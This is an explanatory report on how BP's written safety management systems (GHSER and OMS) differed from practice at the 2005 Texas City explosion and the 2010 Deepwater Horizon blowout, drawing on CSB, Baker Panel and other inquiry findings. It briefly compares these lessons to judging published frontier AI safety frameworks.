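# Paper safety management systems at BP Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

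## The two accidents and BP's safety management systems

BP is a London-based oil and gas company. In March 2005 an explosion wrecked part of its refinery at Texas City, Texas, and in April 2010 a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas) at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico sank the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Before each accident, BP had made written commitments to prevent such disasters and had a company-wide system of rules, responsibilities and audits for carrying them out. It rewrote that system between the two accidents. After each accident, investigators found that people had not worked as the documents described.

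### The explosion and the blowout

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City, the third-largest refinery in the United States, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without drawing any off, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid erupted into the open air from a vent stack of 1950s design. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. Fifteen contractors died, all in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the stack's drum, and 180 other people were injured, according to the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal body that investigates industrial accidents and issues no fines.

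At Macondo, about 50 miles off Louisiana, BP held the lease and designed the well, and Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned and operated the rig. On 20 April 2010 the crew was plugging the well so that a production facility could use it later. The cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, and BP and Transocean staff misread the pressure test that should have warned them. The crew then pumped out the heavy drilling mud that had been holding down the oil and gas, which flowed upward for almost an hour before anyone noticed. The crew closed the blowout preventer, a sealing device on the seabed, but oil and gas had already passed it, and they exploded on the rig. Eleven people died and 17 were seriously injured. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) puts the spill at about 4 million barrels.

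### Process safety and personal safety

Both accidents were failures of process safety, which means preventing the releases, fires, explosions and blowouts that can kill many people at once, such as when a corroded pipe splits and fills a yard with flammable gas. Engineers distinguish this from personal safety, which means preventing injuries to single workers, such as a wrist broken in a fall from a ladder. Most workplace safety campaigns focus on personal safety.

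Personal and process hazards also require different protections. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, described personal safety controls as few, fairly simple and largely in the hands of the worker at risk. Process hazards call for a long series of physical controls (alarms, barriers, relief valves) and human ones (procedures, training, supervision), most of which the people in danger may never have seen. At Texas City, the tower would still have overflowed if the contractors in the trailers had obeyed every rule about gloves, ladders and driving.

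A low injury rate is little guide to the chance of an explosion. The usual American measure is the recordable injury rate, the number of reportable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 employees a year. At a refinery whose 2,000 workers put in 4 million hours a year, a rate of 1 means 20 injuries, nearly all of them cuts, sprains and falls. If nobody maintained the relief valves, the yearly chance of a major explosion might rise from one in a thousand to one in fifty, but the count would stay at about 20 in every year without an explosion, which is nearly every year. If a handrail campaign then cut the count to 15, managers would see an improvement. BP's own version of the rate would hardly rise even after a disaster because, as the CSB noted, it counted a death the same as an injury.

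In the third volume of its Macondo report, the CSB collected cases of major accidents at sites whose safety records had looked good. A Phillips chemical plant had run for several million working hours without a lost-time injury before explosions in 1989 killed 23 workers. The Tesoro refinery at Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a fire killed seven in April 2010. BP's chief executive had praised Texas City for its "best year ever" in 2004, based on its injury figures. On the day of the blowout, visiting executives were aboard the Deepwater Horizon, partly to celebrate its injury record.

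The CSB picked the cases on this list because they involved explosions, and many sites with low injury rates never have a major accident. The cases can therefore show that a low rate is poor evidence of safety from explosions, but not that it is a bad sign. There is some reason to expect personal and process safety to go together, because both kinds of accident mostly come from weaknesses in how a site is run. The Baker Panel accepted this but held that a good personal safety system does not ensure a good process safety system. It found that injury rates had not predicted process safety performance at BP's five US refineries.

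Specialists divide safety measures into lagging indicators, which count harm or failures after they happen, and leading indicators, which describe the state of the safeguards beforehand. The injury rate and the number of leaks are lagging indicators, while the share of equipment overdue for inspection is a leading one. Leading indicators matter more for process safety because major accidents are too rare, and their causes too varied, for past accidents to predict the next one. They do not guarantee safety either, since a vessel can fail a week after passing its inspection.

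In April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a standard that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts releases with the gravest consequences, such as a death or a large fire.
- Tier 2 counts smaller releases.
- Tier 3 counts challenges to a safety system, such as the opening of a relief valve.
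- Tier 4 covers how well safeguards and management routines perform, for instance whether inspections and training happen on time.

The CSB observed that the upper two tiers apply across the industry, while the lower two tend to be specific to one company. This is a problem for outsiders because the numbers that are easiest to compare are available only after harm has occurred, while the early warnings are kept in each company's own records, in its own units.

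### What a safety management system contains

A safety management system is the set of written policies, procedures, responsibilities and checks by which a company says it controls its hazards. It includes what engineers call management of change. Before a refinery replaces a valve with one of a different make, for example, somebody has to make sure that the new valve will not create a new danger.

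The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, enforces a process safety standard with 14 elements, including management of change, hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, the mechanical integrity of equipment, and compliance audits. The standard sets objectives and leaves employers largely free to choose how to meet them.

The top layer of BP's own documents was a policy. In January 1999 John Browne, then chief executive, committed the company to "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment". This was too general to guide a specific task such as fitting a valve. Below it, a company-wide expectation required managers to have every change formally assessed and approved. Group standards and engineering practices added technical requirements, and the refining business had minimum expectations of its own. The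 bottom layer was the site procedure, which in a typical plant sets out who fills in the form, which engineer reviews it, which drawings need updating, and who must sign before a new valve goes into service.

BP expected each business unit to assess itself every year and to sponsor an external audit at least once every three years. These checks can vary widely in depth. An auditor may confirm that the refinery has a written procedure for changes. She may take twenty completed forms out to the plant and compare them with twenty valves. Or she may ask whether the engineering review, carried out exactly as written, would have caught a dangerous valve, which takes far more time and requires knowledge of refining.

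### GHSER and OMS

Until 2008 BP's company-wide safety management system was "Getting Health, Safety and Environment Right", or GHSER. Its 13 elements included leadership, risk assessment, contractors, facilities design, management of change, incident analysis and audit. The elements set expectations that every business unit had to meet, but each unit designed its own system for meeting them. The CSB later wrote that GHSER covered personal safety and, to a limited extent, process safety, but that the reports it required for corporate leaders concentrated on personal safety.

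More of the process safety content was in a lower-level standard, which BP issued in May 2001, partly in response to three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland the year before. Managers had to identify the hazards of a facility and reduce the remaining risk until it was "as low as is reasonably practicable". In its strict form, this test allows a company to decline a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In 2006 BP replaced the standard with one on integrity management, which it described as an improvement. Its refineries had until the end of 2008 to implement the new standard in full. The Baker Panel compared the two texts and noticed that the section on hazards no longer included the older wording. The new standard required operations to "identify and mitigate" risks but didn't state how far they had to reduce them.

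BP responded to Texas City with the Operating Management System (OMS), which it announced in 2006, piloted in 2007 and phased in across its operations from 2008 to replace GHSER. OMS dealt with process and personal safety together, and BP intended it for drilling as well as refining. Each operation had to keep a register of its risks, update it yearly, and assess itself against OMS at least once a year. Supporting technical practices prescribed methods such as the hazard and operability study, a systematic search for hazards and operating problems in a design, and layers of protection analysis, which estimates how much each independent safeguard reduces the likelihood of an accident. BP had a separate major accident risk process for rare catastrophes, including offshore blowouts, because it had concluded that ordinary risk assessment handled them badly.

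The CSB judged OMS the more structured and rigorous of the two systems, and the documents seem to support that judgment. The Deepwater Horizon accident is therefore more instructive, since Texas City alone could be blamed on a vague rulebook, but BP had a much better one by April 2010.

### Who investigated, and for what purpose

Most of what is known about how both systems worked in practice comes from inquiries after the accidents, and the inquiries had different tasks. BP immediately began its own investigation of Texas City, under the executive John Mogford. The investigation's interim account, BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), is dated seven weeks after the explosion. BP commissioned the Baker Panel because the CSB, five months into its own work, urgently recommended an independent review.

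| Subject | Body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City | CSB | Find the technical and organisational causes, including the part played by BP's London management and by OSHA |
| Texas City | OSHA | Enforce workplace safety law; BP agreed to a $21 million fine in September 2005 |
| Texas City | BP team under John Mogford | Establish the circumstances and root causes and propose corrections |
| Texas City | Audit team under James Stanley, a former US Labor Department official | Review the refinery's processes and operations for BP, to give added assurance of safe running |
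| BP's five US refineries | Baker Panel | Assess corporate oversight, safety culture and safety management systems |
| Macondo | CSB | Examine the blowout in the manner of its Texas City inquiry, at the request of a congressional committee |
| Macondo | National Commission, appointed by President Obama | Find the causes and recommend reforms |

A joint team from the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator also examined Macondo, as did the Interior Department, the National Academy of Engineering, the Deepwater Horizon Study Group, BP, and Transocean. Civil claims went to a federal court in Louisiana.

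These tasks limit what the findings can show. The Baker Panel was instructed not to assign blame for any past event. It wrote mainly about deficiencies and left out much of what BP did well. It also measured BP against a standard of excellence rather than the law, so its criticism of a practice does not mean that BP broke a rule. OSHA's citations concern legal compliance and provide little evidence of whether a lawful practice was wise.

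The inquiries also worked from different evidence. The CSB wrote that fear of legal liability had limited what BP and Transocean gave to investigators and the public after Macondo. Important documents came out only from 2013, through the court case and after Transocean had fought the CSB's subpoenas for years, so the earlier reports had less evidence to draw on. The CSB's later report has a different weakness. The congressional committee chose the agency for its past work on BP, so its investigators had already reached their conclusions about Texas City when they came to Macondo, and they may have been too quick to find the same problems there.

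### Paper systems and three kinds of gap

The Baker Panel contrasted safety systems that staff followed in practice with mere "paper systems". In this report, a paper system is a safety management system whose documents exist but do not govern, or do not control, the hazard they describe. This can happen in at least three ways. Suppose a company requires every fuel tank to have an alarm that warns of overfilling, and requires operators to test the alarm each week.

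A coverage gap means that a company has not applied its safety management system to the place where the hazard is. For example, a company might buy a fuel depot and plan to apply its rule requiring tank alarms there later. Before it does, a tank without an alarm could overflow.

A compliance gap occurs when a rule applies but people do not follow it. For example, an operator signs the test sheet for a tank alarm every Friday without walking out to the tank, and the alarm has not worked since spring.

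An effectiveness gap exists when people follow a rule but the hazard remains. For example, an operator might test an alarm every week by pressing a button that sounds the horn. The button tests only the horn, so the operator doesn't discover that the float that should trigger it has rusted in place.

This classification is this reference's own, not the investigators', and real cases will not always fit it neatly. If the operator skips the test because the instructions describe an alarm that somebody removed years ago, he has broken the rule, but the rule was also worthless. The distinction is still useful because each gap is found in a different way. The timetable for introducing the system may be enough to reveal a coverage gap, if an outsider can obtain it. Finding a compliance gap requires comparing the signed sheets with the tank. An effectiveness gap can exist even when the records are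 perfect, so finding one requires an inspection by someone who understands floats.

The BP record therefore raises the questions of which of these gaps existed before each accident, and who inside or outside the company had the evidence to see them in time. It also raises the question of how far the lessons of BP's two systems apply to judging frontier AI safety frameworks. Several developers of advanced artificial intelligence now publish these documents, which state what dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Readers of such a framework are in much the same position as readers of BP's public statements about OMS in 2009, because they can see the promises but not most of the practice.

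## What accident investigators found at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account of how BP's written rules worked in practice at Texas City. Investigators reached the refinery the morning after the explosion. They interviewed 370 people, read more than 30,000 documents, tested the instruments, and brought in specialists in blast damage, distillation and human factors. They also took five years of readings from the unit's control computer to compare the start-up that ended in the explosion with earlier ones. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) acknowledged that BP supplied documents and interviews voluntarily. The physical evidence was less complete, because rescuers had moved debris and changed valve positions without keeping a record.

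### The start-up procedure

The tower that overflowed separated a light liquid from a heavier one, which drained through a valve at the bottom to storage tanks. BP's procedure required operators to fill the tower until the level gauge read 50 percent, or about 6.5 feet, and then set the outlet valve to automatic to hold the liquid at that level. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower, so once the liquid rose above about nine feet, nobody in the control room could tell how much the tower held.

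In the early hours of 23 March, an operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99 percent, and the crew stopped the start-up for the next shift to finish. The actual level was already 13 feet. The day operator resumed the start-up just before ten o'clock with the outlet valve closed. He believed a colleague had told him not to send the heavy liquid to storage, but the colleague believed the instruction was about the light liquid. By 1:04 p.m. the gauge read 7.9 feet and falling, while the actual level was 158 feet.

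| BP's written limit | On 23 March 2005 | Across 19 start-ups, April 2000 to March 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge reading of 50 percent | 97 percent when the day shift resumed | Liquid rose above the gauge's range in 15 |
| Outlet valve on automatic | On manual, and closed for about three hours | Operators often used manual |
| Pressure alarm at 32 pounds per square inch | 33 at 12:41 p.m., 63 when the tower overflowed | Pressure exceeded the alarm limit in 14 |
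| Heating to 275°F | 307°F | Above 275°F in most |
| Heating by no more than 50°F an hour | 73°F an hour | More than 100°F an hour in most |

The 19 start-ups include the accident itself. In that start-up and 17 of the 18 earlier ones, the level went outside the gauge's range, the pressure exceeded the alarm limit, or both. This is a lenient test, since the top of the gauge's range is well above the 50 percent that BP had specified. The crew on 23 March also heated the tower more slowly than most earlier crews had.

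Operators kept extra liquid in the tower and controlled the valve by hand because the level often rose and fell sharply during a start-up. If it dropped too far, the flow to the furnace would stop, which could damage the furnace and halt the work. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for just over five. The CSB concluded that operators knew the danger of a low level but not of a high one. BP's training had not covered the hazards of overfilling, and its list of safe operating limits for the unit gave no maximum level for the tower.

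BP's guidelines required an annual certificate that each procedure was current and accurate. Managers at Texas City certified the start-up procedure every year, although it did not reflect changes to the equipment, such as new relief valve settings. It also gave no instructions for stopping a start-up halfway and handing it to another crew. Operators could write "not applicable" beside a step and continue in some other way. None of the 18 earlier start-ups led to an investigation, and engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they had not known about the departures from the procedure, even though the data were on the refinery's computers.

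BP had a computer program to warn managers when a unit ran outside its limits. Refinery managers cited it in their safety reports to BP's corporate management as an important way to control risk. But nobody had ever activated its reporting function, and it contained no upper limit for the liquid level in this tower.

The start-up procedure shows a compliance gap among operators and managers. Operators ignored its limits, and managers certified it without keeping it up to date. The warning program also shows an effectiveness gap, because it would not have reported a high level in the tower to managers even with its reporting function switched on.

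### The safety review and the trailers

Before restarting a unit after maintenance, the refinery was supposed to carry out a pre-start-up safety review. A technical team would check the alarms, instruments, procedures and training, and senior managers would authorise the start-up. The checklist included confirming that everyone who was not needed had left the unit and neighbouring units. Nobody did the review for this start-up because the process safety coordinator for that part of the refinery didn't know that it applied.

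The policy was still marked "For Comment", and BP formally adopted it only after the accident, but the refinery had been applying it to start-ups after maintenance for two years. Its failure to do so here is therefore better described as a compliance gap than a coverage gap. It may also have been the most harmful omission of the day, since none of the contractors around the unit were needed for the start-up, and the tower could have overflowed without killing them if someone had sent them away.

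BP had a separate rule for placing trailers. Staff had to review each new trailer as a change to the site, and if it would be within 350 feet of a process unit, they had to analyse the location using a workbook from Amoco, which had owned the refinery until its merger with BP in 1999. In September 2004 a team reviewed a double-wide trailer and correctly noted that its location required the analysis. No one on the team had training in the workbook, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead. Contractors moved in that November, although the unit's superintendent had not approved the change and two safety actions were unfinished. Early in 2005, BP placed nine more trailers in the same area without any review. The explosion killed 12 of the 20 people in the double-wide trailer and three in a trailer nearby.

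There was an effectiveness gap as well as a plain compliance gap, because even a properly completed analysis might not have protected the contractors. The 350-foot distance triggered an analysis but did not forbid anything, and the explosion injured people in trailers as far as 479 feet from the drum, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The workbook averaged the number of occupants over a year, which understates the danger to a crowded trailer used for a few weeks of maintenance. Both the workbook and the American Petroleum Institute guideline on which it was largely based underestimated how badly a given blast would hurt people inside a trailer. The guideline's data came mostly from earthquakes, bombs and windstorms acting on ordinary buildings. Better training in the workbook would not have corrected these flaws.

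### Management of change

The trailer review was part of the refinery's management-of-change system, which handled 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year. Its rules covered changes to equipment, operating procedures, occupied buildings and staffing, but operators had changed the start-up procedure in practice without any such review.

The refinery sometimes reviewed staffing changes but did not carry out the reviewers' recommendations. In 1999 it combined two control-panel jobs into one, and the reviewers recommended an extra operator for critical stages of start-ups and shutdowns. In 2001 another team reviewed a plan to give the operator a third unit to run, and recommended two operators during any planned start-up. Managers instead provided a second operator only for certain stages, and on 23 March 2005 one person ran all three units. BP estimated that running the three units took about 10.5 hours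 of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, without the extra work of a start-up.

The 2001 review also recommended a simulator or an effective programme of emergency drills, in which a crew talks through what it would do if something went wrong. The refinery closed the recommendation and stated in its records for April 2003 that it had set up a drill programme, but training audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence of one.

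The refinery's list of changes that needed a safety review did not include budget cuts, and the federal process safety standard did not require a review for changes in organisation, personnel or policy. The refinery therefore had to assess the safety of a new type of valve, but not of a decision to cut a quarter of its fixed costs.

### Instruments known to be faulty

BP's start-up procedure required someone to check all alarms and instruments first. During the maintenance shutdown, operators reported that the tower's level gauge was inaccurate and that its sight glass, a window for seeing the liquid directly, was too dirty to use. Workers replaced the leaking valves that had prevented a repair, but supervisors decided there was too little time and put off fixing the gauge until after the start-up. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because the unit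 was about to start. He then initialled the form to show that the tests were complete. The supervisor who signed another entry, stating that all the control valves worked, knew that one was stuck.

These are compliance gaps, but honest checking would not have caught some of the faults. The gauge's calibration came from a data sheet that had probably not been updated since 1975, so a technician who followed the sheet would have set the gauge wrongly. The blowdown drum, which collected what the relief valves released, had a high-level alarm that technicians commonly tested by pushing its float up with a rod. This was an effectiveness gap, because the test could not reveal that the float had corroded and had a hole in it. The damage is probably why the alarm gave no warning as the drum filled.

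The refinery's hazard assessments also relied on the tower's level instruments. A 1993 study of the unit listed them as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate safety review cited the gauge and alarm as reasons to consider overfilling not credible. But the refinery never put the instruments on its list of critical instruments, and the CSB found no record of work on the gauge in the five years before the accident.

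### The blowdown drum

A company standard that Amoco had first issued in 1977, and that BP later adopted, banned new blowdown drums that, like this one, vented into the open air. Existing ones could stay until the refinery outgrew them or made major modifications, at which point it had to connect them to a closed system or a flare, which safely burns the gas. The CSB identified three occasions that should have triggered the change:

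- In 1985 Amoco converted the tower to its present use.
- In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment.
- In 2003, under BP, corrosion impaired the drum's ability to cool hot vapour with water sprays.

BP managers told investigators that the 1997 work was a "replacement in kind" and so did not count as a modification. The CSB answered that the standard contained no such exemption and that there was no record of anyone relying on one at the time. The CSB's case is strong for 1997 but weaker for 2003, because most people would not call corrosion a modification.

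BP had a cheaper opportunity in 2002, when engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve both units. The smaller line would save $150,000. The refinery manager told them to build only the original project and to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". BP considered a flare again later that year as part of another project. As the estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers reduced the project to what was needed to meet a federal limit on benzene waste. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare system would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

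The CSB considered this a compliance gap that had begun under Amoco. But the standard was also weak, because it let a dangerous drum stay in service until the next major modification. Managers could therefore postpone the expense by describing the work as less than a major modification.

### The dispute over blame

BP's interim report and Mogford's final report of December 2005 emphasised rule-breaking by operators and supervisors. According to the CSB's summary of BP's position, following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. Besides discipline, BP's remedies included a new policy, set out in the final report, that kept occupied trailers out of areas where explosions were possible, and a promise to eliminate the type of drum involved.

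The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". In *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), a slide presentation for a public meeting in Texas City, the agency assigned the root causes to BP's board of directors, senior executives and refinery managers, and none to the crew.

Part of this disagreement is about what a root cause is. The CSB followed industry guidance under which an employee's failure to follow a procedure counts as a symptom of a deeper fault, never as a root cause. It also modelled its inquiry on the Columbia space shuttle investigation, which had looked for causes in NASA's organisation. With this approach, investigators could find that the crew had made serious mistakes, as they did, but they could not find that those mistakes were a root cause of the accident.

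On the rest of the disagreement, the start-up record supports BP's narrow claim. The gauge was wrong, but its reading never fell to 50 percent while the tower was filling, so a valve on automatic would probably have opened and let liquid out.

The record of earlier start-ups makes it hard to blame the accident on an unusually careless crew. Other operators had also run the tower too full and controlled the valve by hand, and managers had let them do so for five years. A crew from one of those start-ups would probably have started with too much liquid that morning too.

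The habit of overfilling can't fully explain the disaster, because 18 earlier start-ups had passed without one on this scale. On 23 March the outlet also stayed shut for about three hours. The only supervisor on shift with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody qualified replaced him. The operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, which the CSB thought had probably impaired their judgment.

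The supervisors' false sign-offs are the best evidence for BP's side. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed them to production pressure and argued that people generally do what makes sense to them at the time. That reasonably explains why an operator would keep the level in a tower too high in order to protect a furnace, but it is less convincing for a supervisor who stopped the alarm tests and then recorded them as complete.

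The corporate explanation involves both money and oversight, and the effects of corporate budgets can be traced to the control room. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25 percent, and Texas City came close to meeting it. That year the refinery cut the number of control-panel operators in this area from two to one, and its central training staff fell from 28 to eight between 1998 and 2004. However, the head of another BP refinery judged the target unsafe and refused to implement it in full, so local managers seem to have had some room to resist. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose in 2004, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that most of the increase went to environmental requirements and to responding to breakdowns and accidents.

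Several of the failures would have cost little to correct. Managers could have activated the reporting function, updated the procedure or put the trailers elsewhere. Lack of attention explains these failures better than lack of money. Cost measures determined half of the refinery's bonus payout and safety a tenth, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. A manager would have earned no extra bonus for spending a week studying old start-up data. The CSB's case is therefore stronger on oversight than on budgets. The start-up record bears most directly on the refinery's own managers, who had the data and certified the procedure.

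### One refinery, seen after the fact

An accident investigation can trace the gap between written policy and practice to details as small as a corroded float or false initials. Few audits go that far, and BP's published policies would not have revealed such details. But the evidence reached outsiders too late to help anyone at Texas City. The start-up data had been accumulating since 2000 on computers that BP's managers could consult but were closed to the public.

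An investigation of one site also cannot show how common such gaps are. The CSB conducted 370 interviews because Texas City had exploded, and it would not have examined a refinery with equally false paperwork so closely if that refinery had avoided an accident. There are a few signs that the hazards were not unique to this site. BP checked its five US refineries afterwards and found 17 blowdown systems that handled flammable material. In December 2005, a tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a start-up, with a failed level gauge and a closed outlet valve, and flames shot out of two furnaces. These examples all come from BP, so they don't show how often other companies had the same problems.

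Hindsight also makes the warnings hard to judge, because they seem obvious to anyone who knows which tower overflowed. In 2003 BP studied the major accident risks at Texas City and listed the top 80, which included neither this unit nor any blowdown drum. The study may have been poor, or the danger may have been harder to see beforehand than it looks now.

The start-up record is less open to this objection than the rest of the evidence, because the CSB compared every start-up in a continuous run, including those that ended well, with limits BP had written before the accident. Investigators found the evidence about the trailer review and the flare line by working backwards from the explosion. Any refinery that makes up to 2,000 changes a year will mishandle some of the reviews, and most of those mistakes will never hurt anyone.

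## How BP's new management system was applied to the Deepwater Horizon

At Texas City, people broke BP's rules or followed rules that did not work. The problem at Macondo was more basic. BP had written a new management system in response to Texas City but had not applied much of it to the rig. The fullest evidence is in the third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Macondo report, which compares BP's corporate requirements with internal documents and testimony from the later court case.

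### What OMS required

Besides the yearly self-assessment and the risk register, two documents under OMS mattered most for drilling. The Major Accident Risk process of June 2008 required the leader of each operation to have someone list the possible catastrophes, such as a blowout, estimate the likelihood and harm of each, and examine the safeguards against it. These studies had to show the risk falling steadily over the years. The Drilling and Well Operations Practice of October 2008 contained BP's rules for planning and drilling wells, including which incidents staff had to report. BP expected all its drilling staff and contractors to know these rules.

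BP hired most of its rigs and did not ask their owners to adopt OMS. Contractors such as Transocean kept using their own safety management systems on board. A Transocean safety manager later testified that one vessel could not run both companies' systems, which seems right, since a crew needs to know which procedure to follow when two conflict. OMS still covered BP's own planning and supervision of the well. BP also had to bring the contractor's system into line with OMS, partly through the contract and partly through a bridging document, the agreement that settles whose safety rules apply on a hired rig.

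The rule on contracts was loosely worded. If an existing contract lacked suitable terms, BP would "endeavor to amend the contract as needed, immediately or on renewal". A manager could therefore leave an unsuitable contract alone until it ran out and still comply with OMS.

### A roll-out in progress

According to the CSB's summary of BP's sustainability reviews, the roll-out was 80 percent complete across the company in 2009 and reached the Gulf of Mexico by that December. Someone in the Gulf drilling group told CSB investigators that the group "had just started this year", meaning 2010. Both statements may be true, since BP's Gulf business also ran production platforms and the drilling group could have lagged behind them. BP had begun the Macondo well under the older rules, and the CSB found no evidence that it later applied OMS to the well.

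| BP requirement | Date of document | Position at Macondo on 20 April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Major Accident Risk process | June 2008 | BP had not studied any hired rig |
| Company-wide practice for assessing safety and operating risks | 2008 | Gulf business not due to conform until June 2010 |
| Drilling and Well Operations Practice | October 2008 | Partly in use; training reached BP's well site leaders on 14 and 15 April 2010 |
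| Process safety conditions in the rig's contract | September 2009 | Not due to take effect until 18 September 2010 |

Well site leaders were the BP employees who supervised the work on the rig. They received their training in the drilling practice 18 months after BP issued it and less than a week before the blowout.

The gap at Macondo was therefore largely a gap in coverage, and BP's internal timetable would have been enough to reveal it. The published percentage was not enough, because outsiders could not tell from it whether the remaining fifth of the business consisted of offices or exploration wells. The documents with the actual dates became public only through the court case.

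In February 2009, BP's Gulf drilling group wrote that "OMS is not an option; it is a requirement", including on contractor-owned rigs, and planned to check how far it already conformed. By January 2010, a draft internal plan included the finding that the group's risk registers often left out major hazards. Whether or not BP counted this as the yearly assessment, it was the kind of finding the assessment was supposed to produce. BP completed the Macondo register later that month without correcting the omission.

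### Loss of well control

In January 2010, three months before the accident, BP's annual engineering plan for the Gulf listed loss of well control, which can lead to a blowout, as one of the two highest major accident risks in drilling there. The other was loss of the riser, the pipe that connects a rig to the seabed. The plan also placed the Deepwater Horizon in its high-risk category.

BP drew up action plans to reduce the risk of a blowout. They included tools for judging how well safeguards worked and measures to prevent a loss of control and recover from one. But the plans applied only to rigs that BP owned, and it owned only one in the Gulf, at its Thunder Horse field. Because contractors owned the others, the CSB inferred that hired rigs carried most of BP's blowout risk. This is a reasonable rough estimate, although the agency didn't calculate the risk of each rig.

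The Major Accident Risk process did extend to contractors, but the requirement was again weakly worded, saying that BP had to "endeavor" to conduct a study with the contractor's cooperation. BP's risk specialist for Gulf drilling testified that the company had not done one for the Deepwater Horizon or any other hired rig.

In May 2008, about two years before the blowout, BP's Gulf drilling managers met a new vice president and saw a presentation on major accidents that drew on the Baker Panel's findings. The presentation included a proposal to review BP's bowties with contractors. A bowtie is a diagram with an accident at its centre, the causes and preventive barriers on one side, and the consequences and remaining defences on the other. BP and the contractor would then divide the barriers between them in a table, so that each barrier had an owner. According to one slide, BP's wells team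 was ultimately responsible for managing the risk.

The CSB found little evidence that BP pursued the proposal. BP did not officially introduce bowties in its own drilling group until January 2010, and no document shows that either company used one at Macondo.

A joint study might have drawn attention to the weakness that mattered on 20 April. Transocean's internal figures showed six recent cases in which gas had pushed mud out of a riser, and the company had recommended treating every warning sign as a kick (an inflow of oil or gas into the well). The CSB argued that BP and Transocean could have used this information to improve planning, training and response. But Transocean already had the figures and could have acted on them without BP.

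### The Macondo risk register

BP's Gulf drilling group still used a 2001 process called "Beyond the Best" for individual wells. It was designed to make drilling more efficient and defined risks as uncertain events that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". Staff could classify a risk under cost or schedule as well as safety or the environment. BP's company-wide 2008 practice dealt specifically with health, safety, security, environmental and operating risks, and it emphasised plans with deadlines for reducing them. BP was moving its Gulf drillers to a tool based on this practice, but the team prepared the Macondo risk register before the switch.

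The team rated the cost of a well-control event at Macondo as "medium", or $1 million to $3 million. The CSB concluded that the entry referred to losing the hole because of a problem inside it, presumably stuck pipe or drilling mud escaping into the rock. Both had already happened at Macondo, so the figure may have been sensible for that event, though it would be far too low for a blowout. The register also mentioned uncertainty about pressures in the rock, which could cause a kick, but treated any kick as controllable. Nobody had assessed what would happen if the crew lost control of one.

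For risks in this category, BP required further reduction only "where cost beneficial". The result of that test depends heavily on which accident one considers. BP paid Transocean $533,495 a day for the rig, according to the National Oil Spill Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). A precaution that took one extra day would have had to cut the chance of a $3 million loss by 18 percentage points to pay for itself. If the loss were $10 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, cutting its chance by one in 19,000 would have been enough, even if nobody put a price on the deaths.

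BP accepted the well-control risk at Macondo and proposed no further action. Its drilling practice required staff to reduce every risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable. The CSB found no document in which BP had analysed whether the safeguards against a loss of control would work.

The register therefore fell short because BP hadn't yet applied its newer method to the well, and people could follow the older method as instructed without considering an explosion.

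### The contract and the bridging document

On 28 September 2009, BP and Transocean signed the 38th amendment to the rig's contract, which revised its health and safety terms. This was an opportunity to add OMS, but the amendment referred to GHSER, the system BP had begun replacing the year before, and mentioned neither OMS nor the drilling practice. According to the CSB, BP had developed contract terms for offshore rigs that included OMS but did not use them here.

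An exhibit to the amendment listed some process safety conditions, including formal hazard studies and an assessment of major accidents, but they would apply only from the renewal date in September 2010, five months after the blowout. The delay was arguably consistent with OMS, which allowed BP to wait for renewal. The reference to GHSER is harder to justify, since BP was rewriting the safety terms anyway.

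The bridging document dated from September 2008 and was five pages long. Senior managers from both companies signed it. Its central table covered six topics:

- fall protection
- personal protective equipment
- travel
- general safe work practices
- incident reporting
- diving

Five of these concern personal safety. Incident reporting can serve process safety too, and the document required the companies to investigate serious incidents and identify root causes within 30 days. But most of the incidents it counted as serious were injuries. It also provided for a joint steering team to meet every quarter, but set no date for the team to start work. The document specified whose rules on harnesses workers should follow, but not which company decided whether a well had passed a pressure test.

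BP's drilling practice called for a bridging document on well control. Yet under the Gulf group's May 2009 guidance, staff were still supposed to connect a contractor's system to BP's "Safe Practices Manual", which was first issued in 2002 and contained little about process safety. Anyone preparing a bridging document would have had to go beyond this guidance to cover blowouts. In February 2010 a BP team found that most bridging documents on hired rigs were outdated or poorly understood.

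An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that the Deepwater Horizon had a bridging document, that managers had signed it, and that it had been updated four times. The auditor would have had to read the document with blowouts in mind to discover that it did not address them.

### The kick of 8 March 2010

Six weeks before the blowout, the crew was drilling at about 13,250 feet when oil or gas entered the Macondo well, an event known as a kick. The well flowed for roughly 30 minutes before anyone noticed, and the crew gained 35 barrels of fluid before bringing the well under control. Transocean considered a gain above 20 barrels less than ideal, and its crews had caught 84 percent of kicks below that level in 2009.

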